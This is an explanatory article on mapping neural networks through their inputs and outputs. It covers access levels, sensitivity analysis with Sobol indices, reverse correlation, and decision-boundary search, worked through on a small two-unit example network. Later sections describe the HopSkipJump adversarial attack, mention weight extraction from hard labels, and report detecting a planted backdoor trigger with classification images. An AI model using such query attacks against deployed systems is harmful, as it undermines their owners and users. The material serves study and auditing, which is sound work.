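# Mapping a neural network's decisions from its inputs and outputs

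## What it means to probe a network through its inputs and outputs

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another using many adjustable values, called weights. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel and returns a number for each thing the picture might show. A language model takes a text and returns a number for each fragment that might come next. The network's builders choose a training procedure that tunes the weights on examples, so nobody writes down in advance which inputs will lead to which outputs. Researchers can find out by studying the computation inside the network, or, without looking inside, by feeding it inputs, recording the outputs, and using these records to map its behaviour.

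People who study a network often have access only to its inputs and outputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, point out that users can often reach a commercial medical model only through an interface that returns predictions, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this kind of access typical of most current third-party evaluations. People who have the weights also work this way, because running a model takes little compute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey methods that examine a network's internals but still call behavioural testing essential in practice.

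### Regions, boundaries and queries

Once training stops, the weights stay fixed and the network is a mathematical function that gives each input one output. Barez and colleagues warn that if the owner later retrains the model, old test results describe a version that is no longer in use. A classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the answer with the largest logit is the label. Inputs can be very long lists of numbers. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each represented by 150,528 numbers. Each picture is then a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the classifier gives every point one of 1,000 labels.

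A decision region is the set of all inputs that receive the same label, and it can consist of separate pieces. A decision boundary is the surface between two regions, where the two top logits are equal. A query is one input given to the model, together with the output recorded for it. Someone with black-box access can send queries but can't see the weights or the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes).

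A chatbot built on a language model usually draws its answer at random from the probabilities that the model computes, so the same question can produce different answers. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) therefore treats the output as a random quantity. Mapping the model then means mapping each input to a distribution of answers, and a single query gives one draw from that distribution.

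### Network A

Nobody can draw a region in 150,528 dimensions, so it helps to have a network small enough for paper. Network A has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units. Each unit applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The network computes

score = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1

and answers "yes" when the score is above 0, otherwise "no". Each hidden unit is either off or on, which leaves four cases to work through:

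- With x1 and x2 both at or below zero, both units are off. The score is −1 and the answer is always "no".
- With x1 positive and x2 at or below zero, the score is x1 − 1. The answer changes at x1 = 1, a vertical line running down from (1, 0).
- With x2 positive and x1 at or below zero, the score is x2 − 1. The answer changes at x2 = 1, a horizontal line running left from (0, 1).
- With both positive, the score is x1 + x2 − 1. The answer changes along x1 + x2 = 1, a sloping segment between the two axes.

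So the boundary has three straight pieces, which meet at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The "no" region is below and to the left of them, and the "yes" region is on the other side.

The decision boundary of network A has corners exactly where it crosses an activation boundary, the set of inputs at which one hidden ReLU unit switches between off and on. Network A has two activation boundaries, the vertical axis for the first unit and the horizontal axis for the second. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes the general case. Activation boundaries cut the input space of any ReLU network into cells, and the network is linear inside each cell. A decision boundary is therefore flat within each cell and typically changes direction as it passes into the next. These bends show where a hidden unit switches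 and can be detected from the labels alone, and attackers have used them to recover a network's weights.

### Five levels of access

How much a query reveals depends on what the network returns. Carlini and colleagues list five levels of output, following Jagielski and colleagues. To compare them, suppose an image classifier computes the logits dog 2, cat 1, car −1 and ship −2. Most classifiers convert logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Here the probabilities are 0.696, 0.256, 0.035 and 0.013.

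| Level | What a query returns | In the example | What it lets an investigator see |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The top label | dog | Which decision region the input lies in |
| S2 | The top label and its probability | dog 0.696 | Whether a change to the input strengthens or weakens the answer |
| S3 | The top k labels and their probabilities | dog 0.696, cat 0.256 (k = 2) | Which rivals are close, and by how much they trail |
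| S4 | All labels and their probabilities | all four probabilities | The gap between any two logits |
| S5 | All raw logits | 2, 1, −1, −2 | The network's complete numeric output |

S1 is label access ("hard-label" in the literature) and the other four are forms of score access ("soft-label"). The largest step is arguably from no number to any number. A label has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. In network A, if x2 is held at −1 and x1 moves from −1 to 2, the score stays at −1 until x1 reaches 0, then rises one for one with x1 and passes zero at x1 = 1. An investigator with labels notices only the change from "no" to "yes" at x1 = 1. An investigator with scores also notices the kink at x1 = 0, where the first hidden unit switches on but the label stays "no".

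Going from S4 to S5 adds little information. The natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so full probabilities already determine every difference. Softmax removes only a common shift, so adding 100 to each logit leaves the probabilities the same. If network A's score is the logit for "yes" and the logit for "no" is fixed at 0, the score can be computed even from S2. At the origin the output is "no" with probability 0.73, so the score is ln(0.27/0.73), which is −1 to within rounding. Rounding does matter in practice, though. Carlini and colleagues note that most earlier attacks that recovered weights assumed logits at 64-bit precision.

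Commercial language models fall at different points on this list. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), some interfaces return only the top logits or log-probabilities, and the cutoff differs between providers. That paper compares a model before and after further training, and with a cutoff of five, the lists returned by the two versions can have few or no entries in common. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained log-probabilities for the first word-fragment of an answer from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the other closed interfaces it tried rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

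Researchers also use "black-box" and "grey-box" differently. Carlini and colleagues treat all five levels as attacks on a black box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class log-probabilities as "grey-box" access, along with some internal activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the position of a company that has the logs and prompts of a system it deploys but lacks the model's weights. A result obtained "with black-box access" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each query returned.

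### The procedure

Making a map takes five steps: choosing inputs, querying the model, recording the outputs, fitting a map to the record, and testing the map on new inputs. The last step is needed because a map, unlike a list of observations, should predict the outputs for inputs that haven't been tried.

Liu and Yang's study went through all five with an AI system as the investigator. They trained neural networks and three other kinds of model to predict stroke patients' outcomes after six months, using 25 facts recorded when each patient entered a large clinical trial. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It had score access, meaning it could run code in which one command returned the audited model's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability to the probability of its absence) for any set of patients, real or invented. GPT-6 Astra chose the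 inputs itself. It ran a median of 12 rounds of code per audit, and each round could send many inputs.

Its map was a surrogate model, a simpler model that reproduces another model's recorded answers. Each surrogate was a formula made of straight-line terms, terms of the form max(x − k, 0) that switch on above a threshold k, and products of pairs of inputs. The median number of terms was 128. Liu and Yang tested the surrogates on the 7,686 patients who had entered the trial after the ones used for training. The average R² was 0.976, where 1 would mean that the formula reproduced all the variation in the model's log-odds. A 42-term formula that a human analyst had specified reached 0.959.

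Those maps are good, but the test patients came from the same trial, so the figure holds for similar patients and not for arbitrary combinations of the 25 inputs. The maps were also least accurate for the neural networks, with an average R² of 0.941 against 0.995 for logistic regression, the simplest kind of model in the study. The typical error on the networks was 0.269 in log-odds, enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into about 57%. An error of that size could matter for an individual patient, though it may not matter for a description of the model's overall tendencies.

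### Probes that go inside

The word "probe" has a second meaning in this field. A probing classifier is a small separate model that researchers train on a network's activations, so the method requires access to the network's internals. For example, they feed sentences to a language model, record the activations at some layer, and check whether the small model can predict each word's part of speech from them. If it can, the activations contain that information, but the network doesn't necessarily use it. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) relays a warning that a more complex probe may pick up features the network doesn't use.

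Researchers with access to a network's internals can also intervene on its units directly. They switch a unit off (ablation), paste in activations from another run (patching) or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering), then observe the output. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that engages with the internals and backs causal claims with interventions like these. In network A, an intervention could change the output at (2, 0) from "yes" to "no" by forcing the first hidden unit to zero. Someone without access to the internals can change only x1 and x2. Setting x1 to 0 produces the same result, but only because no other hidden unit depends on x1. In a network with several layers and thousands of units, changing one input affects many units at once.

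### Older relatives

Engineers studied sealed systems this way long before neural networks existed. In 1921 Franz Breisig described electrical circuits with two pairs of terminals purely by their voltage equations. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* to the general problem in 1956. He imagined an experimenter who works the switches of a sealed device of unknown origin and writes down what happens. Ashby held that everything the experimenter can learn about the device is a re-coding of that record. System identification, the branch of engineering that fits mathematical models to measured inputs and outputs, made this practice routine. Its practitioners have long chosen inputs carefully, because no method can fit a good model to the data that poorly chosen inputs produce.

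Neuroscientists arrived at much the same procedure with living cells. In reverse correlation, which goes back to work by de Boer and coworkers on hearing, the experimenter plays random noise, records when a neuron fires, and averages the sound that came just before each firing. *Maximally Informative “Stimulus Energies” in the Analysis of Neural Responses* explains that if the neuron's firing rate depends on a filtered version of the sound, and the noise is Gaussian and white, the average recovers the filter. *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions* (Meyer, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) reviews later models that added further nonlinearities.

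*The response clamp* contrasts reverse correlation, an open-loop method, with closed-loop control, in which the responses so far determine the next stimulus. Studies of neural networks use both approaches. Some sample inputs at random, while others choose each input based on the previous output. Networks are also easier to probe than living cells, because a network with fixed weights and no random sampling always gives the same output for the same input, and the experimenter can test far more inputs than would be possible before a cell died.

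### Three claims a map might support

People use a map to support claims about what the model does on inputs they tested, what it does on inputs they did not test, and how it produces its outputs. For tested inputs, the recorded outputs are the evidence, and little can go wrong except recording errors or, when the output is random, too few samples.

Claims about untested inputs are inferences, and network A shows how they can fail. Suppose an investigator queries it at many points with both coordinates between 0 and 2, and fits the rule "yes when x1 + x2 is above 1". The rule agrees with every recorded answer and passes a test on fresh points from the same square, so all five steps have gone well. But at (2, −3), outside that square, the rule gives "no" because the sum is −1, while the network's score is 1 and its answer is "yes".

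A copy of a trained network can match the original much more often on ordinary inputs than on unusual ones. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier of clothing pictures on the original's answers. The copies matched it on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures and on 60.2% of inputs made of uniformly random pixels. This gap matters little if the map is meant to predict everyday use, because people are unlikely to send random pixels to a clothing classifier. It matters much more if the purpose is to rule out a rare and unwelcome response somewhere in the input space.

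Claims about how a model works go even further beyond the observed inputs and outputs, because two models can behave identically but compute their outputs in very different ways. Network A has two hidden units that switch on at the axes, as the corners at (1, 0) and (0, 1) suggest. But a program that subtracts 1 from the largest of 0, x1, x2 and x1 + x2 returns the same score for every input without any such units.

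## Measuring how the output responds to changes in the input

The simplest way to vary a network's inputs is to change one number, record the output, and restore the number before changing the next. Investigators can also change several numbers in the same query or draw all of them at random. These methods detect effects that the simplest one misses, but they usually need more queries. All of these methods belong to sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs.

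### One input at a time

At (0, 0), network A has a score of −1 and its answer is "no". Raising x1 alone to 0.9 brings the score to −0.1, as does raising x2 alone to 0.9, so the answer stays "no" in both cases. Raising both to 0.9 brings the score to 0.8 and changes the answer to "yes". The two inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one on the answer depends on the value of the other. An investigator with label access who changed only one input at a time might wrongly conclude that neither input matters in this range.

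This design is nevertheless the most popular practice in the literature, according to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) attributes this to training that makes modellers think in terms of derivatives. For a model with ten inputs, according to Saltelli (2016), the design leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. If each input runs from 0 to 1, the possible combinations form a cube. Starting from the centre, changing one input moves the point at most 1/2, so every query lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With two inputs, that ball is a circle covering 79% of the square, but with ten inputs it fills only 0.25% of the cube, leaving the other 99.75% outside. Even 0.25% overstates the coverage, because the queries lie on just ten lines through the ball.

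For image classifiers, the equivalent method is Occlusion, which covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how the score changes. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face, where covering one eye or the mouth may barely lower the score, but covering both may lower it a lot.

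An input's effect can depend on the starting point, so it helps to repeat the procedure from many of them. In network A, raising x1 from 0 to 0.5 leaves the answer at "no" if x2 is 0, but changes it to "yes" if x2 is 0.7. The Morris method collects many such changes for each input and computes their average and spread. A large spread means that the input's effect varies with the starting point. This can happen because the effect depends on another input or because the response to the input itself is curved. The spread doesn't distinguish between these causes or identify the other input.

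### Several inputs together

An investigator can find out which inputs interact by trying them in combination. Setting each of network A's inputs to either 0 or 0.9 gives four queries. The interaction is the output with both inputs raised, minus the output with only x1 raised, minus the output with only x2 raised, plus the output with neither raised. This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when the outputs are decisions, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, but 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 1 = 0 when they are scores.

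So the inputs don't interact in the score. Each adds 0.9 regardless of the other, and someone who could see the score could have predicted the "yes" at (0.9, 0.9) from the two single changes. The interaction in the label comes entirely from the threshold at zero.

Trying every combination becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. An image divided into an 11 × 11 grid has 121 regions, and there are about 2.7 × 10³⁶ ways to choose which to cover. Researchers therefore test a random sample of combinations to estimate how much each input matters.

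### Shares of the variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', are a standard way to do this. They divide the variance of the output (its average squared distance from its mean) among the inputs and their combinations. To get the first-order index of x1, hold x1 at some value and average the output y over all values of the other inputs. Then let x1 vary and compute the variance of that average:

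S1 = Var(E[y | x1]) / Var(y)

Here E[y | x1] is the average of y for a given x1. The interaction index of x1 and x2 is the share that they explain jointly beyond their separate shares:

S12 = Var(E[y | x1, x2]) / Var(y) − S1 − S2

With more inputs, there are also indices for triples and larger groups. If the inputs are independent, the indices of all the groups add up to 1. An input's total index is the sum of the indices of every group that includes it. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) restates a theorem that connects Sobol indices with Shapley values, the basis of the SHAP method.

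Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Both hidden units of network A then pass their inputs unchanged, and the score is x1 + x2 − 1. Each input has variance 1/12, so the score has variance 1/6. Averaging the score over x2 leaves x1 − 1/2, which has variance 1/12, and the same holds for x2 when averaging over x1. Each input therefore has a first-order index of 1/2. These sum to 1, so the interaction index is 0.

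For the label, we again code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Half the square is "yes", so the mean is 1/2 and the variance is 1/4. For a given x1, the answer is "yes" when x2 exceeds 1 − x1, which happens with probability x1. The average label is therefore x1, which has variance 1/12, so S1 = (1/12) / (1/4) = 1/3. By symmetry, S2 is also 1/3. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two inputs, so each input has a total index of 2/3.

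The range of the inputs matters too. If both run from −1 to 1, only an eighth of the square is "yes", and more than half of the label's variance comes from the interaction:

| Recorded output | Range of each input | x1 alone | x2 alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Label | 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Score | −1 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Label | −1 to 1 | 5/21 | 5/21 | 11/21 |

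The network is the same in all four rows. An investigator who reports that two inputs interact needs to state the output recorded and the range of inputs, because either choice can create or enlarge the interaction. The recorded quantity can also be something other than a score or label. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) allows y to be the model's error as well as its output, and an input that strongly affects the output may have little effect on the error.

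Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If x2 always equals x1, knowing either one determines the score. Both first-order indices are then 1, and because they add up to 2, they can't be read as shares of the score's variance. They also can't show which input the network uses, since a network whose score didn't depend on x2 would have the same two indices. The investigator can break the correlation by drawing each input independently, but if the inputs are a patient's height and weight, many of the resulting queries will combine a height and a weight that no real patient has.

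### Masking parts of an image

Fel and colleagues applied Sobol indices to image classifiers by treating regions of a picture as the inputs. They divided the picture into an 11 by 11 grid of regions and gave each region a number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the region unchanged, 0 replaces it with a plain baseline such as black, and values in between fade it partway. A set of 121 numbers, one for each region, is called a mask. They drew each region's number separately, so the numbers are independent even though neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

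The method generates two sets of 32 masks, A and B, spaced more evenly than purely random draws. For each region, it copies all the masks in A and replaces only that region's number with the one from B. This adds 121 × 32 masks, for a total of 32 × 123 = 3,936 queries per picture. The total index of a region is half the average squared change in the score caused by the replacement, divided by the variance of the score. Each replacement changes one region, as in Occlusion, but the other 120 regions have a different random setting each time, so interactions affect the result.

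Comparing total with first-order indices shows which inputs interact. Fel and colleagues found that the ear tips in a picture of a lynx mattered only when an eye was visible.

The main competing method was RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which completely covers random parts of the picture and averages the masks, weighting each by the score it produced. LIME also covers several regions at once, but it fits a simple model to the results. Fel and colleagues gave RISE 8,000 queries per picture, about twice as many as their own method.

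They first tested whether the most important pixel on each map lay inside a box that people had drawn around the object. With the classifier ResNet50 on the Pascal VOC photographs, it did in 89.6% of cases with total Sobol indices and 86.4% with RISE. Always choosing the centre of the picture would have scored 69.6%. The Sobol method took 6.4 seconds per picture and RISE took 13.2. GradCAM, which uses the network's activations and gradients, scored 90.4% in 0.015 seconds, so an investigator with access to the internals can get a map of similar quality about 400 times faster than with the Sobol method.

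A map can score well on this test because it agrees with people about where the object is, even if the network relies on the background. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a deletion test as well. It greys out pixels in order of their supposed importance and tracks the network's score, which should fall quickly if the map is right. Lower numbers are better:

| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
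|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Total Sobol indices | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Integrated Gradients (uses internals) | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |

The Sobol maps beat RISE on all four networks, though on EfficientNet both score close to random pixel deletion. Integrated Gradients, which also needs the network's internals, does better on three of the four. Occlusion does much worse than random deletion. Failing to capture interactions between regions should make a map less informative, but even a map with no information would match the random order, so something else probably went wrong with Occlusion in this test. The table is therefore weak evidence about the harm of changing one region at a time.

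Occlusion was the best method on text. When Fel and colleagues deleted words from film reviews, it scored 0.531 on the language model BERT, against 0.662 for total Sobol indices (lower is better). They explain that their masks removed half the words on average, often including the ones that decided the answer. With masks that removed far fewer words, total Sobol indices scored 0.527. So randomly varying everything at once isn't automatically better, and the size of the changes has to suit the input.

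Masks also create images unlike anything the network saw in training. Darkening dozens of squares in a photograph adds edges and contrasts, and the score may respond to those as well as to the missing content. For the same reason, the choice of baseline affects the result. At (0.8, 0.8), network A's answer is "yes". If "removing" x1 means setting it to 0, the score falls to −0.2 and x1 looks essential. If it means setting x1 to 0.5, the middle of its range, the score is 0.3 and the answer doesn't change. The deletion test can't show which baseline is right, because it also replaces pixels with an arbitrary colour.

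A Sobol index also has no sign, so a region that raises the score can have the same index as one that lowers it. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a version that takes the sign from Occlusion. It did better than the unsigned version on most of the pointing tests, where photographs often contain several objects, but worse on the deletion test, which used pictures with a single object.

More recent papers modify this method. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) fits a polynomial to the classifier and computes the Sobol indices from its coefficients. These indices describe the polynomial, so they are accurate for the classifier only to the extent that the polynomial fits it well. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) examines several image alterations at once and treats a single neuron as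 the output, which requires access to the network's internals.

### Averaging the noise

Reverse correlation, which neuroscientists developed for living cells, needs only labels. The investigator feeds the classifier random noise, alone or mixed with a picture, sorts the noise patterns by the answer they produced, and subtracts one average from the other:

c = (average noise when the answer was "yes") − (average noise when the answer was "no")

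The result is called a classification image, because it has one number per pixel and can be displayed as a picture. Bright pixels pushed the answer towards "yes" and dark ones towards "no". Researchers usually read it as a template. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) explains that this reading assumes the observer multiplies each input pixel by the template's value there and adds up the results.

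If we draw noise for network A uniformly from the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the "yes" points fill the upper right triangle and average (2/3, 2/3), while the "no" points average (1/3, 1/3). The classification image is the difference between these averages, (1/3, 1/3). It gives both inputs equal weight and points at right angles to the middle piece of the boundary, x1 + x2 = 1, so the template is exactly right within this square.

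The result is right partly because the square happens to be symmetric about the diagonal. If the boundary were 2x1 + x2 = 1.5, the same calculation would give (11/24, 1/6), a ratio of 2.75 to 1 where the true ratio is 2 to 1. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, state that for the estimate to be unbiased, the noise must be spherically symmetric, meaning that it has no preferred direction, as with Gaussian white noise. Correlated noise also distorts the average, because an input that the network ignores will show up in the average if it varies with an input that the network uses. Correcting the average for the correlations between inputs turns it into an ordinary least-squares regression.

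Borji and Lin tried the method on a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They fed it a million pictures of white noise and averaged the ones it assigned to each digit. The network labelled most of the noise "8", but the averages for 0 to 7 looked like those digits. To test the averages, they classified real digits by choosing the average that matched best, which gave 25.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. Averages from logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, didn't look like digits but reached 47.6%. So a classification image that people can recognise may not describe the classifier well.

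The method did much worse on photographs. Borji and Lin tested it with a million noise images on ResNet152, a network that chooses among 1,000 classes. The averages classified 0.18% of photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The network assigned no noise images to 564 of the classes, and three other networks put the whole million into one or two classes. Borji and Lin had shrunk the noise images to save computing time, so larger ones might have worked better.

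They had more success with planted faults. They put a small cross in the corner of half the zeros in the training set and relabelled those zeros as ones. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the fault. But the classification images had a bright spot where the cross had been. The cross always appeared in the same place, which suits a method that averages pixel by pixel.

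Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, used reverse correlation to compare networks with people. They added 20,000 different noise patterns to a face midway between the average man's and the average woman's. VGG-Face, a network first trained to identify individual people, then classified each noisy face as male or female. Its classification image correlated at 0.73 with one from 16 human observers. AlexNet, first trained to sort objects into categories, classified the gender of test faces with 89.3% accuracy, but its classification image correlated at −0.04 with the human one.

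Another of Song and colleagues' results weakens their conclusion that AlexNet relied on completely different information from people. They applied each classification image as a template to 26,902 real faces. The one from VGG-Face separated women from men by 1.62 standard deviations, but the one from AlexNet separated them by only 0.35, and in the wrong direction. AlexNet itself was right about nine times in ten, so its classification image must have missed most of what the network uses on real faces. AlexNet may use different information from people, but the experiment didn't identify it.

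Noise is also an unusual input for a network. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) found in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* that, compared with people, popular image classifiers are unusually susceptible to white noise and less impaired by noise in which neighbouring pixels vary together. A network's responses to white noise may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary pictures. One remedy is to randomise more meaningful features than pixels. *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (2018) varied the shape and texture of computer-generated 3D faces, so that every input was still a face. Borji and Lin trained a generator briefly on digits and needed only about 100 of its images to get recognisable averages, although some of the resemblance to digits presumably came from the generator.

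Better noise doesn't help when the network responds in opposite ways in different regions. Take a classifier that answers "yes" when x1 and x2 are both above 1/2 or both below it. Raising x1 past 1/2 changes the answer to "yes" if x2 is above 1/2 and to "no" if x2 is below it. These effects cancel over the whole square, so the "yes" and "no" points both average (1/2, 1/2) and the classification image is zero. The first-order Sobol indices are also zero, but the interaction index is 1, which shows that the output depends on the two inputs jointly. Spike-triggered covariance, an extension of reverse correlation, can also detect this dependence by comparing how the inputs spread around their average.

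The problem is milder for network A. If the noise covers the square where both inputs run from −2 to 2, the classification image again points along the diagonal, because the network treats its two inputs alike, but almost three quarters of the boundary's length inside that square is vertical or horizontal. Noise confined to x1 between 0 and 2 and x2 between −2 and 0 gives (1, 0), the correct direction for the vertical piece. However, an investigator would have to know roughly where that piece was before choosing the noise.

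## Locating the decision boundary with queries

An investigator can find a point on the decision boundary by starting with two inputs that have different labels. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between them, and the investigator can narrow down where by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends have different labels. Testing small random steps from that point then shows which way the boundary faces, so a search can follow it to other points. These steps need only label access, though some of the methods below use scores to make fewer queries.

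### Bisection

Bisection finds a point where the label changes on the line between two inputs that the network labels differently. Each step queries the midpoint of the remaining segment. If the midpoint has the same label as the first input, the search continues in the second half; otherwise, it continues in the first half. Each query halves the remaining length, so the search takes about log2(distance / tolerance) queries, rounded up. Locating the change to within a millionth of the line's length takes 20 queries.

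On network A, take the line from (0, 0), a "no", to (2, 1), a "yes". The point a fraction t of the way along is (2t, t):

| Query | t | Point | Answer | Crossing lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | yes | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | (0.5, 0.25) | no | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | (0.75, 0.375) | yes | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | (0.625, 0.3125) | no | 0.3125 and 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.34375 | (0.6875, 0.34375) | yes | 0.3125 and 0.34375 |

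The score along this line is 3t − 1, so the true crossing is at t = 1/3, the point (2/3, 1/3). Someone with score access could have found it from just the scores at the two ends, −1 and 2. The whole line lies in one linear cell, so the score changes at a constant rate and reaches zero a third of the way along.

Bisection finds one crossing and can miss others. Suppose the answer along some line is "no" up to 0.2, "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3, "no" from 0.3 to 0.8, and "yes" after that. The first query, at 0.5, returns "no", so the search discards the first half of the line, which contains two of the three crossings. If both ends of a line have the same label, there is no reason to start bisecting, so any crossings between them are missed. For example, network A answers "yes" at both ends of the line from (2, −2) to (−2, 2), but "no" between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Querying evenly spaced points first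 would help, but it could still miss a region narrower than the spacing.

With more than two classes, the investigator also has to decide what counts as a change. A line from a dog image to a ship image may pass through a region the network labels "cat". Bisecting on "dog or not dog" finds the edge of the dog region, whichever class is on the other side, while bisecting on "ship or not ship" finds the edge of the ship region.

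Random outputs are a bigger problem because one unlucky label makes the search discard the half that contains the crossing, and later queries can't recover it. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts boundary search to classifiers with random outputs. The rest of this section assumes that the same input always gets the same label.

### Which way the boundary faces

Near a boundary point, a flat piece of boundary is fully described by its normal, the direction at right angles to it. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate the normal from labels alone. They take many small steps in random directions, reverse the ones that land on the original side, and average the results:

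g = (1/B) × [φ(x + δu₁)u₁ + … + φ(x + δu_B)u_B]

Here x is the boundary point, u₁ to u_B are random vectors of length 1, and δ is the length of the step. The sign φ is +1 if the step lands in the new region and −1 if it doesn't. The calculation is similar to the one behind a classification image, except that the noise is confined to a tiny sphere around x.

Suppose we query network A at four points, each 0.1 from its boundary point (2/3, 1/3). The points in the directions (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) give "yes". The points in the directions (−0.8, −0.6) and (0, −1) give "no", so we reverse those directions to (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The average of the four resulting directions, (0.3, 0.6), is an estimate of the boundary's normal. It is about 18 degrees off the true normal, which points along (1, 1).

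The estimate can go wrong in several ways. If the steps are too long, they reach places where the boundary has already turned. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true normal is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

where d is the number of input values, S is the score gap between the two sides, ‖∇S‖ is its steepness at the point, and L limits how quickly its gradient can change. To keep the error fixed, the step therefore has to shrink in proportion to 1/d. The proof assumes a smooth score, which a ReLU network doesn't have, but within a flat piece the problem disappears. At (2/3, 1/3) any step shorter than 0.47, the distance to the corner at (1, 0), sees only the sloping piece.

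Steps can also be too short, because bisection never lands exactly on the boundary. If the starting point is slightly inside the "yes" region and every step is shorter than the remaining gap, all the answers are "yes" and give no information about direction. Having many dimensions makes this worse, because a random direction is then nearly at right angles to the normal. In d dimensions, typically only about 1/√d of the step goes towards or away from the boundary, which is 1/388 of the step for a picture with 150,528 values. The starting point therefore has to be much closer to the boundary than the length of a step. In *PopSkipJump*'s summary of the original settings, the step is √d times the bisection tolerance, and the tolerance is d^(−3/2) of the distance to the original picture. With these settings, each bisection takes 26 queries for a picture of this size.

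The last source of error is chance. If 90 of 100 steps land in the new region, the average label is 0.8 (labels are +1 or −1), and any chance unevenness in the 100 directions skews the estimate. Chen and colleagues reduce this error by subtracting the average label from each label before averaging the steps. They prove that this lowers the variance when the labels are sufficiently unbalanced.

Even so, 100 queries give a very poor estimate of the normal for a large picture. With perfectly balanced labels, the geometry of random directions implies that the estimate is typically about 89 degrees from the true normal in 150,528 dimensions. Reducing the angle to 60 degrees would take about 79,000 queries. Chen and colleagues start with 100 queries per estimate and increase the number as the search goes on. This is enough for their search because it moves many times, and a direction only slightly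 better than random still makes progress. Measuring the boundary's orientation at one point would take far more queries.

### Moving along the boundary

HopSkipJump is an attack. It looks for the smallest change to a picture that alters the classifier's answer, which means travelling along the boundary towards the point nearest the original. It repeats three moves:

- Bisect between the current picture, which has the new label, and the original.
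- Estimate the normal at the boundary point.
- Step along the normal into the new region, halving the step if it lands somewhere with the wrong label.

The next bisection starts from this new position, so it meets the boundary at a different place. In round t, the first step tried is the current distance to the original input, divided by √t.

If the original input is (0, 0) in network A and the search starts from (2, 1), bisection reaches (0.667, 0.333), which is 0.745 from the origin. The search then steps along the true normal to (1.194, 0.860), and bisecting back towards the origin gives (0.581, 0.419), at a distance of 0.716. Another round gives (0.547, 0.453), at 0.710. The nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0.5), at 0.707, so two rounds have removed most of the excess distance.

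Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact normals, smooth scores and suitable step sizes, the search converges to a point where the line to the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property, but other points may have it too. Chen and colleagues also warn that a search starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can get stuck at a poor solution.

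HopSkipJump was tested on 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. When any new label would do, the median distance between the altered image and the original was 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000. A distance of 0.84, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about half a step on the 0–255 brightness scale. The earlier Boundary Attack, which proposes random moves and discards those that lose the new label, reached 36.86 and 2.71 after the same numbers of queries. Requiring a particular new label was much harder, and HopSkipJump's median distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

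Researchers also use boundary points to measure the surface's distance and curvature, and its bends to locate hidden units.

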